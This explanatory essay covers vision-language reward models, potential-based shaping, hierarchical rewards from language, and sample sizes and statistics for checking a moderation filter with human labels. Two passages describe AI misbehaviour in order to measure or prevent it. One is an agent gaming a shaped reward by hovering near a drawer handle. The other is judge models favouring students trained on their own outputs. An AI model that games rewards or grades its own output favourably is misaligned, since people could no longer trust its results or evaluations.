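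A general improvement in reward models may not remove such errors either. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recorded robot episodes and found none that was good at every kind of task. They also trained two models of their own, partly on videos of successes paired with instructions that the robot had not carried out. In three simulated tasks, more accurate reward models produced more successful agents (correlation 0.83). Yet when Luo and colleagues used the larger of Lee and colleagues' models on the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6 percentage points. Average accuracy seems to help predict average success, but it is a poor guide to a specific error that training will amplify.

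### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Another approach accepts that the interpreter will make mistakes and limits what they can do. In potential-based shaping, an agent gets its main reward from a reliable signal, such as a sensor that detects an open drawer. The interpreter only estimates how promising each state s is, a number called its potential, Φ(s). When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

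F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, a number up to 1, discounts later rewards. The agent therefore gets paid for changes in potential, not for being in a promising state.

Suppose an open drawer is worth 1 point, and the interpreter gives 0.5 to any state with the gripper near the handle. If the agent received that 0.5 as reward at every step, it could earn 50 points by hovering near the handle for 100 steps. With shaping and γ = 1, it earns the increase in potential when it approaches the handle, loses the same amount when it moves away, and earns nothing for hovering.

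The same cancellation happens over any sequence of states. When all the extra rewards are discounted and added up, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

total extra reward = γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

where T is the number of steps. If the potential of the last state is set to zero, the total is −Φ(first state), whatever the agent does in between. Every policy gains or loses the same amount from a given starting point, so the best policy remains the best even if the potentials are nonsense.

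In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learned the potentials from image comparisons of the kind Wang and colleagues used. They used small models, whose answers were correct between 48% and 75% of the time depending on the task. One model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, regardless of the order. When they added the learned scores directly to the true reward, agents learned worse policies on three of the five main tasks. With potential-based shaping, agents learned faster on all five than with the true reward alone. In a separate door-opening test, agents still learned the task when every comparison was wrong, though they learned slowly at first.

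The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so the agent may still not find it in the time available. Shaping also requires a correct reward for success, because without one the shaping total would be the same for every policy and the agent would have nothing to learn from. Shaping therefore suits a drawer task where a sensor can detect success, but it can't help if the one-sentence description is the only statement of what people want.

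### Rewards for what to do and how to do it

People often care how a robot does a task as well as whether it finishes. A workshop might want its robot to lace all the spokes on one side of a wheel before starting the other, and to move slowly while it holds the rim. An ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action. If the state doesn't record which step the robot did last, no such reward can fully express a preference about the order of steps.

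*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward in two. One part scores the choice of the next subtask, given the current state and the previous subtask. The other scores each action, given the subtask in progress. GPT-4o writes both parts as code from a description of the wanted behaviour, and the system adds them to an existing reward for completing the task.

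In three simulated settings, the researchers compared this with having GPT-4o write a single ordinary reward. The table shows how often the resulting policies reached the highest possible score for the task and the stated preferences together, counting only rewards that still let the agent complete the task.

| Setting and preferences | Single reward | Two-part reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue: deliver all supplies of one type first, and avoid danger zones while carrying them | 12.5% | 69.2% |
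| Household: alternate apples and eggs, and avoid a stool when handling eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen: chop vegetables in a given order | 10.0% | 92.9% |

In the household setting, the single rewards often penalised closeness to the stool only when the robot picked up or put down an egg, so the robot didn't learn to avoid the stool on the way. In the kitchen, a single reward could in principle have expressed the right order, but the code had to work out from raw coordinates which vegetable the robot was chopping, and only one attempt did this correctly.

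Thirty people then watched videos of the agents and rated how well they followed the written preferences, from 1 to 5. Fifteen rated the rescue agents and fifteen rated the kitchen agents. In the rescue setting, agents trained with two-part rewards scored 4.64 overall, against 3.46 for the others. Most of the difference came from the order of deliveries (4.76 against 2.42), while ratings for avoiding danger were similar. In the kitchen, the scores for the order of chopping were 4.47 and 1.70.

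The participants judged whether the agents followed the text, so their ratings don't show whether the text described the right behavior. The two-part method also needs a list of subtasks and a working reward for the task itself, which a workshop with only a sentence would not have. But it produces code that a programmer can read before training starts, and a penalty that applies at the wrong moment is easier to find in that code than in a score that a vision-language model assigns to an image.

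## How many labels it takes to check the result

A programmer can find mistakes in a policy or a reward by reading it, but people have to judge individual cases to find out what a trained model does with it. A forum that trained its filter without labels still has to decide how many comments its moderators should check before relying on the filter.

Suppose they draw 59 of last week's comments at random and judge each one, and the filter turns out to agree every time. If the filter were wrong about 5% of comments, the chance of this would be

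0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 0.048

A worse filter would be even less likely to pass, so the moderators can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%.

The theorem that gave 1,450 labels for training the filter gives almost the same number for this check. Training had to select one rule from 2<sup>100</sup>, but the check tests only one rule, so |H| is 1 and the formula gives 3.0 / 0.05 = 60 labels. The moderators must finish the filter before they draw the sample. If they try 20 versions of the policy on the same comments and keep one that makes no mistakes, |H| is 20 and they need about 120 labels.

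The people checking the result have to set the sample size in advance, because it depends on how many mistakes they will accept.

| Mistakes allowed | Comments needed to show an error rate below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

### Looking for missed violations

These 59 comments reveal very little about the violations a filter misses. If 2.7% of comments break the rules, as in ModerationBench's random sample of Bluesky posts, the 59 will include one or two violations on average. A filter that never removes anything would have a one-in-five chance of passing the test.

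To show that the filter misses fewer than 5% of violations, the moderators need to check 59 violations and find that it caught all of them. Because about 2.7% of comments are violations, finding 59 means labeling about 2,200 comments (59 / 0.027). Checking for wrongful removals takes far fewer labels, because the moderators can sample 59 comments directly from those the filter removed.

Recall estimates are also imprecise when a sample contains few violations. Gemini caught 16 of the 24 unsafe posts in that random sample, so its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 84%.

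Large platforms in the European Union face this problem by law, since the Digital Services Act requires them to report indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that regulators should interpret the word as precision and recall. Otherwise each platform could choose whichever figure flatters it. To make recall affordable, they recommend stratified sampling, in which a classifier sorts the posts into groups and people read a larger share of the groups likely to contain violations. Here is how that might work for 10,000 comments on the forum:

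| Group | Comments | Read by moderators | Violations found | Estimated violations in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by the filter | 400 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Left up, but suspicious | 600 | 200 | 20 | 60 |
| Left up, apparently harmless | 9,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

After 600 verdicts, the estimated recall is 200/260, or 77%. However, finding no violations among 300 comments from the last group shows only that fewer than 1% of that group break the rule. That could still be 90 comments, which would lower recall to 200/350, or 57%. The moderators can't leave this group out of the check, because it would contain any polite sneers that the filter confidently misreads.

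### Sampling from real use

A random sample supports conclusions only about the set of comments it was drawn from. If the moderators test the filter on comments that a teacher model wrote, they learn only how it handles the kinds of insults that model generates.

Suppose the forum opens a politics section that soon supplies 10% of its comments, and the filter misjudges 30% of those political comments. This adds three percentage points to the overall error rate, and last year's sample can't reveal it. A new sample of 59 from the whole forum would include only about six political comments. The moderators need 59 comments from the politics section to show that the filter's error rate there is below 5%.

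They also need a new sample whenever they edit the policy, retrain the filter or switch to a new version of the interpreter, because each change produces a different filter. They can't test the filter on comments already used to train it, since training on near copies of a test can hide problems elsewhere. The sample for the rim-polishing robot has to come from its own attempts, not from wheels that mechanics polished.

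*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that lets a large platform draw a new sample every day from what users viewed. The system samples widely seen and risky content more often, then corrects for this in the estimate. It counts views instead of posts, so an insult that a thousand people read counts a thousand times as much as one that a single person read. A language model labels the sample, and the platform tests that model against a set of trusted labels.

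### Human labels inside weak supervision

Some methods that appear to do without human labels still use them for checking. Data programming is a form of weak supervision, which trains models on labels from imperfect rules and other cheap sources. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined five ways of training on such labels, using eight English datasets. Researchers had typically used a set of correct labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the correct labels with labels from the same imperfect rules, the trained models barely outperformed the rules.

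A handful of correct labels per class was usually enough to make the methods work, but a developer could also train directly on those labels. With about ten per class, direct training did better than one of the best weak-supervision methods on most of the datasets, though weak supervision kept an advantage with fewer than five. Training on the weak labels first and then the correct ones worked well, but with 50 correct labels per class, the weak ones added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. The correct labels helped most when about half of them contradicted the rules, which supports having moderators focus on the interpreter's mistakes.

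*Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reproduced these results but argued that the datasets were too easy. Most had few classes of similar size, and some of the rules were poorly written. On two harder tasks, sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types and product reviews into 31, training on correct labels alone needed more than 1,000 of them to match training with the rules. Part of this difference comes from the number of classes, because 1,000 labels for 77 classes is only about 13 per class. It is harder to explain that way why, on a task with ten classes, better rules raised the number of correct labels needed from about 800 to 1,600.

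Their task closest to moderation was finding unfair clauses in websites' terms of service, where over 90% of sentences belong to one class. A law graduate student wrote the rules. A model trained only on 200 correct labels reached an F1 of 0.35, while one trained first on the rules' labels and then on the correct ones reached 0.58. This favours combining the two, but the combined method also used the correct labels to decide when to stop training on the rules' labels. Both studies therefore agree that weak supervision needs some correct labels, but they differ on how many make the rules unnecessary.

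Both used fairly simple rules, and language models now provide much better weak labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), TikTok hate speech classifiers trained on 3,800 labels from one language model did as well as those trained on 3,800 human labels, or slightly better. With a second language model, the human labels did slightly better. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) found that human labels worked better than the same number of machine labels, but that using many more machine labels narrowed the gap.

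A developer can't predict how accurate a model's labels will be, or judge their accuracy without human labels to compare them with. In *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026), one small language model labelled posts for two tasks, and people checked about 250 posts in each. The model agreed with them on 88.8% of posts in the first task and 55.6% in the second. In the first, it missed nearly half of the positive cases. In the second, it found almost all of them, but nearly three-quarters of the posts it flagged were false alarms.

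### Correcting many machine verdicts with a few human ones

The human verdicts in such a check can also correct the machine's. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, have a model judge a large number N of cases. People judge a much smaller random sample of n cases, and the model judges that sample too. The estimate is

estimate = (model's average over the N cases) − (average of model's verdict minus human verdict over the n cases)

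The second part measures the model's bias, so subtracting it removes the bias. The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (model − human) / n + variance of model / N)

Suppose the forum's filter removed 2,200 comments last year, and the moderators want to know what share of the removals were correct. They judge a random sample of 200 and uphold 100. A second model upholds 116 of the same 200, including 18 that the moderators rejected, and rejects 2 that they upheld. The model also upholds 60% of the other 2,000 removals.

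The model's bias is (18 − 2)/200, or 8 percentage points, so the estimate is 60% − 8% = 52%. The variance of the differences is about 0.094 and that of the model's verdicts is 0.24, which gives a margin of

1.96 × √(0.094/200 + 0.24/2,000) ≈ 0.048

| Method | Estimated share of right removals |
|---|---|
| Moderators' 200 verdicts alone | 50% ± 6.9 |
| Model's 2,000 verdicts alone | 60% ± 2.1 |
| Both combined | 52% ± 4.8 |

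Using the model alone gives the narrowest margin of error, but the estimate is biased. Without the model, the moderators would have to judge about 425 comments instead of 200 to match the margin from combining their judgments with the model's.

The method assumes that both sets of cases come from the same population, although Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to some kinds of distribution shift. If machine verdicts are plentiful, it saves labels when

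variance of (model − human) < variance of human verdicts

For yes-or-no verdicts, a formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that the left side equals the rate of disagreement minus the square of the bias. The right side is θ(1 − θ), where θ is the true share. In the example, the left side is 0.094, well below the 0.25 on the right.

The condition is much harder to meet when violations are rare. If 2.7% of all comments break the rule, the right side is only 0.026. Even a model that agrees with the moderators on 97% of comments would make the estimate less precise than one based on the moderators' verdicts alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which also corrects machine verdicts with human ones, likewise found the largest advantage when the true share is near one half. So the forum would gain more by using the method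 on removed comments than on everything its members post.

A later version, *PPI++* (2023), gives the machine verdicts less weight when they match the human ones poorly, with a guarantee of always improving on human labels alone. In *No Free Lunch* (2025), Mani, Xu and colleagues showed that this guarantee holds only for large samples, because the weight has to be estimated from the same few human labels. With n human labels and normally distributed data, the correlation between machine and human labels must exceed 1/√(n − 2) for the method to improve on human labels alone. That threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100. A decent interpreter should usually exceed it, but the moderators would be assuming so before they had much evidence.

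The savings are also limited, however many verdicts the machine gives. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that machine verdicts can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the human labels. If the judging model is no more accurate than the model it judges, ρ² is at most one half, so the gain is at most a factor of two. An interpreter only as accurate as the forum's filter could therefore save the moderators at most half their work.

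### When the moderators themselves disagree

All these calculations assume the human verdicts are correct. If the filter is perfect but the moderators misjudge 5% of comments, the chance that all 59 verdicts match is again 0.95<sup>59</sup>, so the filter would fail the test about 95% of the time. Even ModerationBench's annotators, whose kappa was 0.81, would probably fail such a test against each other on that benchmark's mix of posts.

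The moderators can reduce the problem by having two people judge each comment separately and then discuss any disagreements. This corrects careless mistakes, but it doesn't settle cases that the policy leaves open, such as self-mockery, which are better reported separately. If 55 of the 59 comments are clear and the filter gets all 55 right, its error rate on clear comments is probably below 5.3%, and the other four show where the policy needs another sentence.

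When the policy itself is in dispute, labels made by applying it can show that the filter follows it, but not that the policy is fair. Members who judge the same comments without reading the policy would provide evidence about its fairness, though they may disagree too. Wei and colleagues point out a similar gap in the Digital Services Act, which doesn't specify what a platform should measure accuracy against. The Act's definition of moderation covers both illegal content and breaches of a platform's own terms, so a filter could do well by one standard and badly by the other.

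Moderators should also record their own verdicts before they see the filter's. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), GPT-4 reached an average F1 of only 0.47 on a set of subjective labelling tasks, measured against the majority label of five people who had worked without its help. Models scored significantly higher against labels from annotators who had reviewed a model's suggestions first.

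### A teacher that grades its own student

Having the interpreter that produced the training data grade the filter would be cheaper than using human labels, but the interpreter would approve any misreading it had passed on. When a student corrects some of its teacher's mistakes, as the film-review classifier did with negative reviews, the teacher also counts each correction as an error. Dorner and colleagues proved that on yes-or-no tasks, if several classifiers get everything right that the judge does, plus some cases it gets wrong, the judge ranks them in exactly the reverse of their true order.

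Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured the bias in general-purpose language models. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate students on each set of answers. The three models then judged pairs of students against each other. Suppose one judge picks its own student in 62% of comparisons, and the other judge picks that student in 38%. The first judge's figure is then 24% higher than the 50% average of the two. The bias score averages this excess across both judges.

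| Teachers and judges | Bias with Mistral 7B as student | With Qwen 2.5 14B as student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large for two pairs and almost absent for the third, so it isn't inevitable. It was greater for subjective questions than for those with a definite answer, and greatest for the smallest students. Both findings are a concern for a small filter that judges insults. The judges could hardly recognise their own students' writing, so asking a judge whether it is grading its own student wouldn't help.

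Much of this bias seems to come from writing style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. These percentages don't apply to a filter that returns only "remove" or "keep", because its output has no writing style to favour. The risk there is that both models misread the policy in the same way, which this experiment didn't measure.

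The bias was smaller when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. With the Mistral student, the bias score was 23.6% when teacher and judge were the same model, 8.9% when they were different models from one series, and 2.8% when they came from different series by the same developer. In a separate test on human-labelled comparisons, giving the judge instructions and rewording the answers did little to reduce the bias. Adjusting the judge's scores using a further set of held-out cases worked best, reducing the excess of errors in favour of related students from 17.8 percentage points to 7.3.
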